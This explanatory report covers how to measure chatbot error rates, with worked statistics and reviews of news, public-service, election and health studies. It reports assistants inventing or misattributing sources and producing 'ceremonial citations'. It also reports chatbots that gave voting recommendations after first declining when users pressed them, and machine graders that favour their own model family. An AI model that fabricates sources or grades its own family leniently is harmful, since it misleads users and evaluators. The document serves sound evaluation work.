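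Machine graders can be biased as well as inaccurate. Research cited by the AI Security Institute suggests that they tend to give higher marks to models from their own family and can favour longer answers or a particular style. So a public body that compares ChatGPT with Gemini shouldn't rely on a grader from OpenAI or Google alone. The grader's instructions can also affect the marks. *Reliable but Design-Sensitive* (2026), which had language models label tweets, treats the design of the labelling task as a source of uncertainty, alongside model choice and variation between repeat runs. A simple check is to grade some answers with two versions of the instructions and see whether the error rate changes.

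NAAIMES tells evaluators to check machine grades against human judgements on a representative sample. Two numbers come out of that check. Sensitivity is the share of truly faulty answers that the grader flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The testers can use them to correct the rate:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the grader flags 18% of answers, with a sensitivity of 0.8 and a specificity of 0.9. The true error rate is then (0.18 + 0.9 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.9 − 1) = 0.08 / 0.7, or about 11%.

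For example, out of 1,000 answers, about 114 are faulty, and the grader catches 91 of them and misses 23. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 886 sound answers, or 89. About half of its 180 flags are therefore false alarms. Because sound answers outnumber faulty ones, even a fairly small error rate on sound answers produces many wrong flags.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) applied it to 65,704 pairs of points from reviews of scientific papers, using GPT-5.4 to judge whether the points in each pair were similar. On 164 pairs with known labels, GPT-5.4 had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, much better than the grader in the example above. None of those 164 pairs came from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume that the error rates were the same for such pairs, which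 they call plausible but untested.

A grader with a specificity of 0.9 should flag about 10% of answers even if every one of them is sound. If it flags fewer, the correction formula gives a negative error rate, which researchers typically replace with zero. Missed faults are a worse problem. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a machine grader for AI agents that handle transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the known kinds of fault. In one batch it flagged nothing, so no formula could recover the true error rate from its results.

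### How uncertain the corrected rate is

The 11% is less certain than it looks because the testers only have estimates of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the true specificity were 0.88 instead of 0.90, the corrected rate would be about 9%, and at 0.92 it would be about 14%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for the combined uncertainty. For an error rate r, a flagged rate p, sensitivity se and specificity sp, it is

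variance of r = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − r)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + r² × se(1 − se)/m₁] / (se + sp − 1)²

where n is the number of machine-graded answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and faulty answers in the hand-checked sample. The 95% margin is 1.96 times the square root of the variance. With 2,700 machine-graded answers, and 100 sound and 100 faulty ones checked by hand, the margin on the 11% is about ±8 points. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 19%. (This treats the 2,700 answers as independent, which is generous.)

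About nine-tenths of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of specificity, so the testers would do better to check more sound answers and fewer faulty ones. With 170 sound answers and 30 faulty ones, the margin falls to about ±6.5 points. Lee and colleagues suggest finding the best split with a small pilot of around ten answers of each kind.

It is unclear whether the machine grader is worth using. If the team had ignored it and graded 200 randomly chosen answers by hand, the margin of error would have been about ±4.4 points. Checking the machine also requires 100 faulty answers. At an 11% error rate, graders would have to read about 900 randomly chosen answers to find that many, and those hand grades alone would give a margin of about ±2 points.

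Lee and colleagues work out when a machine grader with this correction beats hand grading for the same amount of human work. The grader has to be right about 92% of the time on both sound and faulty answers if the true error rate is 11%, and about 96% of the time if it is 5%. None of the seven graders they tested on a large set of human preferences met this condition, although the strongest came close. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on an easier benchmark. Newer models may do better, but a public body would have to test that on its own questions.

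Another method starts with the error rate in a random hand-graded sample. The testers adjust that rate by a fraction of the difference between the share of all answers that the machine flags and the share it flags in the sample. The better the machine's marks track the human ones, the larger the fraction. In the pension example it would be about a half, and 200 hand-graded answers would give a margin of roughly ±3.7 points, a modest improvement on hand grading alone. If the machine's marks don't track the human ones, the fraction falls towards zero and the estimate moves towards the hand-graded rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found methods of this type more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction.

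The hand-graded sample has to have the same underlying error rate as the answers under test, so a team can't reuse last spring's sample if the chatbot has improved since then. The Rogan–Gladen correction does allow the team to reuse it, as long as the grader is still as likely to accept sound answers and reject faulty ones as it was before.

That condition can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the machine grader, Mistral Large, scored it 12.7 points lower. Correcting both scores with one shared hand-checked sample increased the error, putting Gemma 33 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19 to 49 points behind. The same correction didn't suit both models because the grader barely distinguished correct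 answers from incorrect ones for Gemma but did noticeably better for Qwen. Using a separate sample for each model gave an interval that included the true difference, but it ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead. The method that starts from the hand-graded answers correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead, at about 15 points.

The models and graders in that test are weak by current standards. But a monitoring body faces the same risk whenever a company updates its chatbot, because a grader calibrated on the old version may misjudge the new one. Fiedler recommends watching sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is 0.7 in the pension example. The correction divides by this number, so at 0.2 every one-point error in the flagged rate becomes a five-point error in the result. He also asks evaluators to say whether their rates are corrected, how large the hand-checked sample was and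 whether the same sample was used for several systems. If the grader is poor, he asks them to make weaker claims.

All these corrections assume that the human marks are correct. If the human graders have a kappa of 0.57, the machine's marks can reflect their disagreements, and none of the margins above include that.

For a body that publishes rates regularly, the practical approach is probably to hand-grade a random sample of each product's answers in every round and machine-grade the rest. A machine grader is still a good way to find faults. In the example, it flags 486 of the 2,700 answers, and about half of those are wrong.

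### Many answers to few questions

Suppose a body collects 2,700 answers by asking several chatbots the same 30 questions, 90 answers to each, and people grade 45% of them as faulty. The usual formula for the margin is

1.96 × √(0.45 × 0.55 / 2,700) = 0.019, or ±1.9 percentage points

This assumes that the answers are independent, but the difficulty of a question affects all 90 answers to it. If a chatbot gets the rule on pension ages wrong on Monday, it will probably get it wrong on Tuesday, and other chatbots may too.

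Statisticians describe this with a correlation, ρ, which is 0 if the answers to a question are right or wrong independently of each other, and 1 if they are all right or all wrong together. With m answers per question, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. For 90 answers per question, even a correlation of 0.05 makes this factor 1 + 89 × 0.05 = 5.45. The margin of error grows by the square root of the factor, to about ±4.4 points.

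The correlation of 0.05 is an assumption, and it may be optimistic. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) measured correlations of 0.59 to 0.95 when models attempted the same coding problems repeatedly. Those figures are probably too high for this example, because answers from different chatbots in different countries should be less alike than repeat runs of one model. They are more realistic for a body that asks one chatbot the same question every day.

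| Correlation within questions | Equivalent number of independent answers | Margin in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,700 | ±1.9 |
| 0.05 | 495 | ±4.4 |
| 0.59 | 50 | ±13.7 |
| 0.95 | 32 | ±17.4 |

At the higher correlations, the 2,700 answers provide little more information than one answer to each of the 30 questions. The same problem affects Full Fact's ten weeks of daily runs. At a correlation of 0.59, some 1,540 answers to 22 questions would provide as much information as about 37 independent answers. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, avoids this problem by averaging the 30 runs of each of its 225 scenarios before doing any statistics. Treating all 6,750 runs as independent would have made its standard errors, the basis of these margins, about 5.5 times too small.

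Questions can also overlap. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, written at Anthropic, Miller (2024) looked at a reading test with several questions about each passage. Allowing for the shared passages made the standard error three times larger. Five pension questions that depend on the same rule change would have a similar effect, so testers should treat them as a group.

Whether having only 30 questions limits the result depends on what the research body claims. NIST's statistical guidance, NIST AI 800-3 (February 2026), summarised in its *New Report*, separates accuracy on the test questions from accuracy across the wider set of similar questions. If the correlation is 0.59 and the research body claims only that 45% of answers to these 30 questions were faulty, the margin is about ±1.2 points, because it asked each question 90 times. If it claims that 45% of answers to news questions are faulty,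 the margin is ±13.7 points, because a different 30 questions could have given a very different rate. NIST found that two models can differ clearly in accuracy on the test questions but not across the wider set.

The wider claim also assumes that the 30 questions are roughly a random sample. When experts have picked them for being difficult, neither the ±13.7 margin nor any other margin of error covers the resulting bias.

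For the wider claim, adding questions helps much more than adding repeats. Miller gives an example in which question difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial. Asking every question twice cuts the variance by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five-ninths, but no number of repeats can cut it by more than two-thirds. In the news example, with a correlation of 0.59, spreading the same 2,700 answers over 900 questions, three to each, would give a margin of about ±2.8 points instead of ±13.7. Writing and checking 900 questions is much more work than doing so for 30, which is presumably why small sets are popular.

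The usual 95% interval is also too narrow for small sets of questions. *Position* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the true rate was known. With 100 independent questions, the interval contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and it did worse with fewer. The standard adjustment for grouped questions also gave intervals that were too narrow in small samples, so the ±4.4 is likely to be a little too small. The usual formula fails when a chatbot gets everything right, because it gives an error rate of 0% with no margin of error. For 30 independent answers with no faults, the Wilson interval, one of the alternatives that Bowyer and colleagues recommend, runs from 0% to about 11%.

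Some researchers recommend Bayesian methods for grouped data. NIST and the AI Security Institute have both developed statistical models that estimate differences between systems and between questions at the same time. In a test on 22 language models, NIST's statistical model gave narrower intervals than simple averages but required more assumptions. A small public body could do without such a model if it first averages the answers to each question and accurately reports how many questions it has.

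### Weighting the rate by use

An overall error rate should weight routine and complicated questions by how often people ask them. If 80% of real pension questions are routine, and chatbots get 5% of routine questions and 30% of complicated ones wrong, the error rate users experience is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 30% = 10%. The unweighted rate on a test set split evenly between the two types would be 17.5%.

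Splitting the set evenly and applying the weights afterwards loses no precision here. With 500 independent answers of each kind, the weighted rate of 10% has a margin of about ±1.7 points, compared with ±1.8 for a set of 800 routine and 200 complicated ones. For the complicated questions, which are of most interest, the even split reduces the margin from ±6.4 points to ±4.0.

The weights are a bigger worry. If routine questions are 90% of the total, the error rate is 7.5%, and if they are 70%, it is 12.5%. That range is wider than the sampling margin, and asking more questions won't narrow it. Testers without usage data should therefore publish the separate rates next to the weighted one, so that anyone who later gets better data can recalculate it.

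### Small changes and rare faults

A public body that repeats its test will want to know whether chatbots are improving. Suppose the error rate falls from 10% to 8%, a fifth fewer wrong answers. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, with no more than a 5% risk of announcing a change that isn't real, the number of independent answers the body needs in each round is

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.92) / 0.02² ≈ 3,200

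Confirming that the rate had halved to 5% would take only about 430 questions. The required number grows with the square of the precision, so confirming a small improvement takes a very large number of questions. NAAIMES advises evaluators to do this sort of calculation, called a power analysis, when deciding how many questions to use.

Asking the same questions in both rounds helps, because a difficult question is difficult both times, so much of its effect cancels out. For this reason, Miller recommends comparing systems question by question. If scores on the same question correlate at 0.5 between rounds, the 3,200 falls to about 1,600. This is another reason to keep a fixed core of questions.

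Rare faults are even harder to measure. If a chatbot gives 3,000 independent answers and none is dangerous, the true rate of dangerous answers could still be 0.1%, since a chatbot with that rate would produce 3,000 clean answers about 5% of the time. If a million people asked such questions, a 0.1% rate would mean 1,000 dangerous answers. When a test finds no dangerous answers, the upper limit on the rate is roughly three divided by the number of answers. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026), who works for a security company, traces this kind of bound to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand and gives 299 clean tests as the number needed to rule out a rate of 1%. Ruling out a rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 clean tests.

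The upper limit of 0.1% assumes 3,000 independent tests with no dangerous answers, so 3,000 clean answers to only 30 questions provide far less assurance. Using a machine grader is not an easy way to reach that number. With a specificity of 0.9, it would wrongly flag about 300 of 3,000 sound answers, and a person would have to read each one. With a sensitivity of 0.8, it would also miss a fifth of dangerous answers, which raises the upper limit to about 0.125% even if every flag turns out to be false.

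## Error rates found for news, public services, health and voting

In 2025, the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU) had journalists at 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries grade chatbots' answers to questions about the news. The study was similar to the hypothetical test in which people graded 2,700 answers to 30 questions. The best-known result in the EBU's report, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), is that 45% of answers had at least one significant issue. The report's appendix gives a much lower figure for serious factual errors, about 17%, so 45% is not the share of news questions that chatbots got wrong.

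### How the broadcasters ran the test

The BBC ran the first round alone, using chatbot answers from December 2024. For the second, the organisers took the most common searches by BBC audiences, added data from the EBU, and kept the 30 questions that the most broadcasters had covered. The questions ranged from "Who is the Pope?" to "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?". The organisers ignored difficulty when choosing them, so the set was not designed to make the chatbots fail.

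Eighteen broadcasters translated the questions and four asked them in English. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, each broadcaster put the questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity (a chatbot built around web search), opening a new chat every time. Finland's Yle asked them in two languages, so there were 23 sets of 30 questions for four assistants, or 2,760 possible answers. Refusals, technical failures and illness among graders reduced that to 2,709. The 271 journalists also graded 353 answers to local questions that some broadcasters had added, so each journalist graded about 11 answers in total on average.

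The graders didn't know which assistant had written an answer. They rated it on accuracy, sourcing, the separation of opinion from fact, context, and "editorialization", which means adding a value judgement that the cited source doesn't contain. The possible ratings on each criterion were no issues, some issues or significant issues. An inaccuracy was significant if it could materially mislead the reader. Staff at each broadcaster then checked whether the evidence supported each significant rating. This check was better suited to removing unjustified ratings than to finding missed errors, so if anything it probably lowered the error rates.

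Two parts of the set-up suited the broadcasters' aim of seeing what the assistants did with their journalism, but made the answers different from those that ordinary users get. Every question began with a request such as "Use BBC News sources where possible", which few people would include. Many of the broadcasters also lifted the technical blocks they normally use to keep AI companies away from their websites, and restored them after the test. With those blocks in place, the assistants would often have had to rely on other sources.

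### What the 45% contains

Of the answers evaluated, 45% had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind when minor ones are included. Sourcing was the most common problem, with significant issues in 31% of answers, followed by accuracy (20%), context (14%), and opinion and editorialization (6% each). Many answers had significant issues in more than one category.

The appendix to *News Integrity in AI Assistants* gives the counts for each assistant, from which most of these percentages come:

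| Share of answers with | ChatGPT | Copilot | Gemini | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any significant issue | 36% | 37% | 76% | 30% |
| Significant sourcing issue | 24% | 15% | 72% | 15% |
| Significant factual inaccuracy | 20% (135 of 678) | 18% (124 of 675) | 14% (94 of 675) | 16% (111 of 681) |
| Any factual inaccuracy, including minor ones | 51% | 45% | 50% | 46% |
| Significant misquotation, among answers with quotes | 11% | 4% | 20% | 11% |
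| Significant lack of context | 10% | 23% | 13% | 10% |

Gemini had by far the worst overall score, almost entirely because of sourcing, but the fewest serious factual inaccuracies. The organisers counted an answer with no link to a specific page as a significant sourcing failure, and 42% of Gemini's answers had no such link. Graders also noted claims about sources that were wrong or impossible to check in 54% of Gemini's answers, compared with no more than 4% for any other assistant. For example, one answer given to Canada's CBC referred to what "CBC News reports highlight" about the Los Angeles fires, but none of the five sources it listed was from CBC.

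The EBU suspects that the prefix was partly responsible. Gemini may have responded to "use CBC sources" by mentioning CBC without using its articles. If so, part of the 72% reflects how Gemini handles an instruction that hardly any users give. The prefix is less likely to explain the missing links, since the other three assistants received the same instruction and usually supplied links.

Without Gemini's results, the share of answers with a significant issue falls from 45% to about 34%. Across all four assistants, 464 of 2,709 answers (17%) had significant factual inaccuracies. The report's own accuracy figure is 20% because it also includes misquotations, and on that combined measure all four assistants fall between 18% and 22%. Gemini's advantage on facts disappears on the combined measure because it misquoted people so often, and it also disappears if minor inaccuracies are counted. The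 76% figure is therefore a poor measure of how often Gemini got the news wrong, but the appendix doesn't show that Gemini was the most accurate assistant.

The headline of the EBU's press release, *Largest study of its kind shows AI assistants misrepresent news content* (2025), gives the rate as "45% of the time". That overstates the finding, because a correct answer without a link is unhelpful but doesn't misrepresent anything. Some of the sourcing failures, however, were serious misrepresentations. When Radio France asked whether Elon Musk had done a Nazi salute, Gemini attributed its answer to Radio France and quoted a lewd joke from one of the broadcaster's satirical programmes as if it were reporting.

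ChatGPT and Copilot, like Gemini, sometimes gave links to pages that did not exist. When the Belgian broadcaster VRT asked Perplexity about the "Gulf of America", the assistant listed nine VRT pages as sources but referred to only three of them. The rest included a 2012 article about mumps. Yle's journalists used the term "ceremonial citations" for references that look thorough but don't support the claims.

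Many of the factual errors were old facts presented as current. Pope Francis died in April 2025, yet in late May three of the four assistants still named him as pope in answers to at least one broadcaster. Copilot did so in an answer that included the date of his death. In an answer to the BBC, it also described a bird flu vaccine trial in Oxford as under way, citing a BBC article from 2006.

The rates varied widely by question. 48% of answers to "Is Trump starting a trade war?" had a significant issue other than sourcing, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries are hosting the 2026 World Cup. Because the rates varied this much and there were only 30 questions, the margin of error for news answers in general is much wider than it would be for 2,709 independent answers.

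The results ranged from 26% at one broadcaster to 67% at another, even though the broadcasters asked the same questions. The EBU advises against treating this as a ranking of languages, since each broadcaster graded only about 120 answers and some newsrooms may have marked more strictly than others.

### The fall from 51% to 37%

The BBC is the only broadcaster with results from both rounds. In its results, the share of answers with a significant issue fell from 51% of 362 answers to 37% of 237. The share with significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31% to 25%, and most of that drop came from Gemini, whose share fell from 46% to 25%. ChatGPT and Perplexity did not improve on accuracy.

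The assistants probably improved, but the comparison is rough. The BBC used paid versions of ChatGPT, Copilot and Perplexity in the first round and free ones in the second, which should have made improvement harder. Coordinating 22 broadcasters meant choosing the questions further in advance, so the second round contained fewer developing stories, which are difficult for assistants. The 237 answers also include answers to local questions, added to make the sample larger. Even if all the answers were independent, the fall of 14 points would have a margin of error of about eight points either way.

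In October 2025 the EBU said it was looking for ways to continue the research "on a rolling basis". No further round appears to have followed by summer 2026. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (July 2026) still gives the 45% and 31% figures. Those figures are based on answers from GPT-4o in ChatGPT and Gemini 2.5 Flash in Gemini. OpenAI had replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the free default before the report came out, so the 45% figure was already partly out of date.

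### Public services: a large test without an error rate

The Open Data Institute (ODI), a non-profit, came closest to testing the pension question from the woman in Leeds. It worked with researchers from NASA and several universities. The team copied 2,781 pages of government guidance from gov.uk and had a language model, Qwen 2.5, write questions and answers from each page (Majithia, Shinde and colleagues, 2026, *The CitizenQuery Benchmark*). The model wrote in the voices of people with different ages, incomes and levels of education, and imitated the style of online forums. Three people checked a sample of 100 question-and-answer pairs.

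Most of the models answered 7,355 of the set's 22,066 questions, and the four ChatGPT models answered 500. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* wrongly describes the findings as drawing on the full set. The team reached the models through APIs and used a machine grader.

The results are not error rates. The grader split each expected answer into separate facts and each chatbot reply into separate claims, then decided which claims the expected answer supported. Precision is the share of the chatbot's claims that have support. Recall is the number of supported claims divided by the number of expected facts, up to a maximum of 1. The score combines the two:

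F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose the expected answer to the pension question contains four facts. One chatbot makes four claims and gets three right, but gives the wrong pension age, an error that could cost the woman five months' income. Its precision and recall are both 0.75, so it scores 0.75. Another chatbot gets all four facts right and adds four true ones from elsewhere on gov.uk. Its recall is 1, but its precision is only 0.5 because the expected answer doesn't mention the extra facts, so it scores 0.67, lower than the chatbot that got the pension age wrong.

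The average scores ran from 0.75 for Kimi K2 to 0.87 for Claude 4.5 Haiku, but this does not mean that 13% to 25% of the answers were wrong. On average, Claude 4.5 Haiku's answers contained nearly 17 more claims than the expected answers had facts. If an expected answer had ten facts, a strict grader would give such a long reply no more than about 0.54. The grader, a small model called Llama 3.1 8B, therefore seems to have accepted many claims that the expected answer didn't contain, or to have counted the same fact several times. Majithia and colleagues compared 100 outputs from their grading process with human judgements and report strong agreement, so lax grading may not be the explanation. But Llama 3.1 8B was also one of the models under test, and the researchers acknowledge that it may have favoured its own answers.

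Every model did very well on some questions and badly on others, and no model's refusal rate exceeded 1.4% when the questions came without worked examples. Computer Weekly reports that Llama 3.1 8B's output wrongly stated that adding an ex-partner's name to a child's birth certificate requires a court order, and that GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, got the rules for Guardian's Allowance wrong. Someone who believed either answer could lose money. The ChatGPT app uses neither model, though, so these examples are weak evidence about the products most people use.

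### Advice on whom to vote for

Before the Dutch parliamentary election of October 2025, the state-funded data protection authority tested whether chatbots could match voters to parties. According to the University of Amsterdam's *Don't ask AI for election advice* (2025), either Geert Wilders's PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA ranked first in more than 56% of cases, and in more than 80% for one chatbot. Other parties barely appeared, even when the voter's positions matched theirs perfectly.

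The 56% isn't an error rate either, because sometimes one of those two parties would have been the right match. How often depends on the mix of voters in the test. If the voters had been spread evenly over ten parties, the two should have come first 20% of the time, so at least 36% of the recommendations would have been wrong, and at least 60% for the worst chatbot. Totals can reveal this kind of fault, which is hard to see in single answers because any one recommendation of a large party looks reasonable.

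A year later, the American public radio network NPR ran a similar but much smaller test. *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (McQue, 2026) reported the results the day before the US midterm elections, and Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) summarises the test. NPR asked five chatbots about races in New York while posing as a liberal, an independent and a conservative voter. All five declined to recommend anyone at first. After two or three prompts, and when told that the user was in a hurry, all but Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative.

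The Dutch authority complained that chatbots recommended the wrong party, whereas NPR treated any recommendation as a failure. A chatbot that always declined to recommend a party would pass NPR's test, but the Dutch testers could not score it.

OpenAI objected that NPR had set out to obtain a particular response and that most voters don't use ChatGPT that way. Anthropic said that Claude's lists responded to the criteria in the prompts, and that in a sample from late September about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for. This usage data suggests that such requests are rare, but it doesn't show how Claude handles them. Without the total number of conversations, nobody outside Anthropic can tell whether 0.01% means a few hundred people or many more.

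### Answers about how to vote

Answers about registration, postal ballots and identification are easier to grade because each state publishes its rules. As with the pension question, the correct answer depends on where someone lives and may have changed recently.

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue (ISD), a non-profit research organisation, tested six models in June 2026. For *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, de la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) consulted current and former election officials and wrote 15 ordinary questions for each of ten states. They added five leading questions per state, built on disputed claims. They asked each model every question once in English and once in Spanish, with web search on, which produced 2,400 answers. Seven analysts graded the answers to the ordinary questions after a language model had picked out possible errors.

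In English, 29% of those answers were incomplete (16%), outdated (6%) or inaccurate (6%), with rounding. ISD says that the outdated and inaccurate answers, 12% of the total, could meaningfully mislead a voter. But its grading rules define an incomplete answer as one that could lead to a rejected ballot, a missed deadline or a wasted trip to the polling station. Incomplete answers could therefore also cause people to lose their votes, so 29% is arguably the better estimate of potential harm.

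GPT-5.5 gave accurate and complete answers 89% of the time and Gemini 3.5 Flash 84%. With 150 English answers from each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The other four models did clearly worse, at between 61% and 66%. DeepSeek V4 Pro relied on past elections in 20% of its English answers, and Meta's Muse Spark twice gave the wrong date for election day.

All six models did worse in Spanish than in English. Overall, the share of accurate and complete answers fell from 71% in English to 55% in Spanish. Muse Spark's share fell to 38%, while GPT-5.5's fell by only seven percentage points. The Spanish answers usually had the main fact right but left out an exception or a step. Testing only in English would not have shown this decline or how much it varied between models.

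ISD chose the ten states partly because their rules had changed or were in dispute, and it warns against treating 29% as a national estimate. It queried five of the six models through an API but had to question Muse Spark by hand in the consumer product, so it advises against comparing Muse Spark's results directly with the others.

The non-profit Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG) commissioned the other large American test from the Dewey Square Group, a public affairs firm. Gardner (2026) reports in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* that the test covered 151,872 answers from seven products about 63 closely fought races. That total includes many kinds of question, so the error rate on voting rules is not calculated from it. Bot Mutiny reports that 13.9% of the answers about voting rules collected in October were outdated or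 inaccurate. In 5.9%, the error could mislead a voter, for instance about a deadline or election day.

Error rates varied more between products than between questions. Claude gave wrong or outdated voting information one time in three, Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten. In one case, Claude gave registration deadlines for a district in Michigan that were later than the real ones, which could lead voters to register too late.

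Anthropic replied that IFPG had done part of the research through an API, so some of Claude's safeguards may have been missing. IFPG said it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar. ISD found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell short on 36% of its English questions. This gives IFPG's results only limited support, because ISD also used an API, so both tests could have the same flaw, and the 36% includes incomplete answers. A published comparison of API and web answers to the same voting questions would settle the argument.

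Another non-profit, the States United Democracy Center, avoided part of this problem by having people submit the questions. CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, reports that users in six swing states put basic election questions to free ChatGPT and to the AI answers in Google Search, in two rounds in 2025 and 2026. Some of the Google accounts had a history of visiting websites sceptical of elections, a feature of real use that clean test accounts lack. The two rounds produced nearly 1,000 responses. The answers improved, but the center's *States United Research Identifies AI Platform Shortcomings* says the tools led voters to authoritative election information less than half the time.

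### Health answers from early 2025

The highest rate for health comes from a study in the journal *BMJ Open*. A research centre at Wake Forest University's medical school in the United States funded the study. According to BMJ Group's *Half of answers to evidence based questions “somewhat” or “highly” problematic*, the researchers asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Grok, Meta AI and DeepSeek ten questions on each of five subjects. They rated 30% of the 250 answers somewhat problematic and 20% highly problematic.

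The researchers classed an answer as problematic if following it without professional advice could plausibly lead someone without medical training to an ineffective treatment or to harm. They chose subjects that already attract misinformation, such as stem cells and athletic performance, and worded the questions to push the chatbots towards bad advice. They acknowledge that this may have overstated how common problematic answers are.

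Closed questions, often with a single correct answer, got much better answers than open ones that asked for a list. Open questions produced 40 of the roughly 50 highly problematic answers. A request for several alternative treatments is hard to answer well if only one works, or none does, and the models refused only two of the 250 questions.

The researchers collected the answers in February 2025, and the journal's publisher announced the study in April 2026. Its press release says that chatbots do not access real-time data by default, which was already a poor description of the main consumer products. The 50% figure describes how early-2025 chatbots answered loaded questions. It is not evidence that half of today's health answers are dangerous or that the problem has gone away.

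### Why the rates can't be ranked

Published failure rates for AI answers about American elections range from 5.9% to 90% in 2026 alone. The 90% figure comes from Forum AI, a company that put more than 3,100 questions on news topics to four chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) reports that 90% of the election answers failed on accuracy, bias or choice of sources, while nearly 36% of the same answers contained a factual error.

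Some of the difference in error rates disappears when the studies' standards are more alike. Serious factual errors appeared in 17% of answers in the broadcasters' study, while outdated or inaccurate information appeared in 12% of answers in ISD's and 13.9% in IFPG's. But the studies used different questions and tested models a year or more apart, so the similarity may be a coincidence. To find out whether chatbots are worse at health than at news, researchers would need to put both kinds of question to the same products in the same month, with the same threshold for failure.

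The figures' age is the other obstacle. The *BMJ Open*, EBU and Dutch figures all describe 2025 systems that companies have since replaced. The ODI tested older and newer models, from GPT-4o, which the broadcasters had also tested, to GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. In June 2026, ISD chose the free default versions for its test, which by then included GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. Those models now have successors too, although some free accounts may still run them. Only IFPG's October figures are recent enough to be much of a guide to what people were using in late 2026.

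| Test | Published figure | What it counts | Questions | Product or API | Answers collected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *BMJ Open* (BMJ Group) | 50% | Advice that could lead to harm or useless treatment | Worded to provoke bad advice | Public chatbots | February 2025; superseded |
| BBC and EBU | 45% | Any significant issue, including a missing link | Common news searches, with a request for the broadcaster's sources | Free products | May–June 2025; superseded |
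| Dutch authority (University of Amsterdam) | 56% | Same two parties recommended first | Voters' political positions | Chatbots | Before the October 2025 election; superseded |
| ODI (Majithia and colleagues) | F1 of 0.75–0.87 | Match with an expected answer; not an error rate | Machine-written, from gov.uk | API | By February 2026; mostly superseded |
| Forum AI (Bloomberg Government) | 90%, or 36% for factual errors | Failure on accuracy, bias or sources | Elections, within a wider news set | Four chatbots | By May 2026; probably superseded |
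| ISD (de la Fuente and colleagues) | 29%, or 12% without incomplete answers | Incomplete, outdated or inaccurate | Voting rules in ten states with changing or disputed rules | API, except Meta AI | June 2026; newer models exist |
| IFPG (Bot Mutiny) | 13.9%, or 5.9% likely to mislead | Outdated or inaccurate | Voting rules | Partly API | October 2026; most recent |

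## Checking whether the cited sources exist and support the answer

In the broadcasters' study of news answers, sourcing was the most common fault, with significant problems in 31% of answers. That figure covers faults from a missing link to an invented quotation, because "source accuracy" combines four questions: whether the link works, whether the page supports the claim, whether the answer represents the source fairly, and whether the source is suitable.

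Suppose a chatbot correctly gives the woman in Leeds a pension age of 66 years and five months, but links to a gov.uk page about help with heating bills. She can't use that page to confirm the answer. Another chatbot gives her pension age as 66 and links to an old newspaper article that also gives 66. The link works and the article supports the answer, but both are out of date.

It is harder to check whether an answer represents its source fairly, because a page can contain the words in the answer and still mean something else. If a newspaper quotes a campaigner who predicts a pension age of 70, and a chatbot writes that the newspaper itself predicts this, a search of the page for "70" will find a match but won't reveal the error.

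Sometimes the cited page itself distorts the evidence. *Gut gemeint, schlecht informiert* (Chernobylskaya, 2026) describes such a case. A 26-year-old woman in Germany asked ChatGPT for recent German studies on how women feel after an abortion. One of the three sources it gave her was a text from a network of abortion opponents, which took figures from the ELSA study out of context. ChatGPT used this text to claim that most women feel guilt and shame afterwards. A tester who compared the answer only with the cited page might well have passed it. To find the fault, the tester would also have to compare the page with the ELSA study.

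Such chains get longer when the source is itself the work of a language model. According to the OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation by Citing Grokipedia*, an entry in the international organisation's log of AI incidents, ChatGPT and Gemini have begun citing an encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI generates with AI. (The entry's text is AI-generated too, and the OECD doesn't present it as an official view.)

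### Citation recall and citation precision

Testers use two measures of how well the cited pages support an answer. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support. Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. These differ from the precision and recall in the Open Data Institute's test, which the institute calculated by comparing each reply with an expected answer, without looking at links.

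Suppose a chatbot's answer about pensions contains ten statements and 12 citations:

| Statements | Citations attached | Citations that support the statement |
|---|---|---|
| 6 fully supported | 9 | 9 |
| 3 with a link to an irrelevant page | 3 | 0 |
| 1 with no link | 0 | 0 |
| **10 in total** | **12** | **9** |

Citation recall is 6/10 = 0.6, and citation precision is 9/12 = 0.75.

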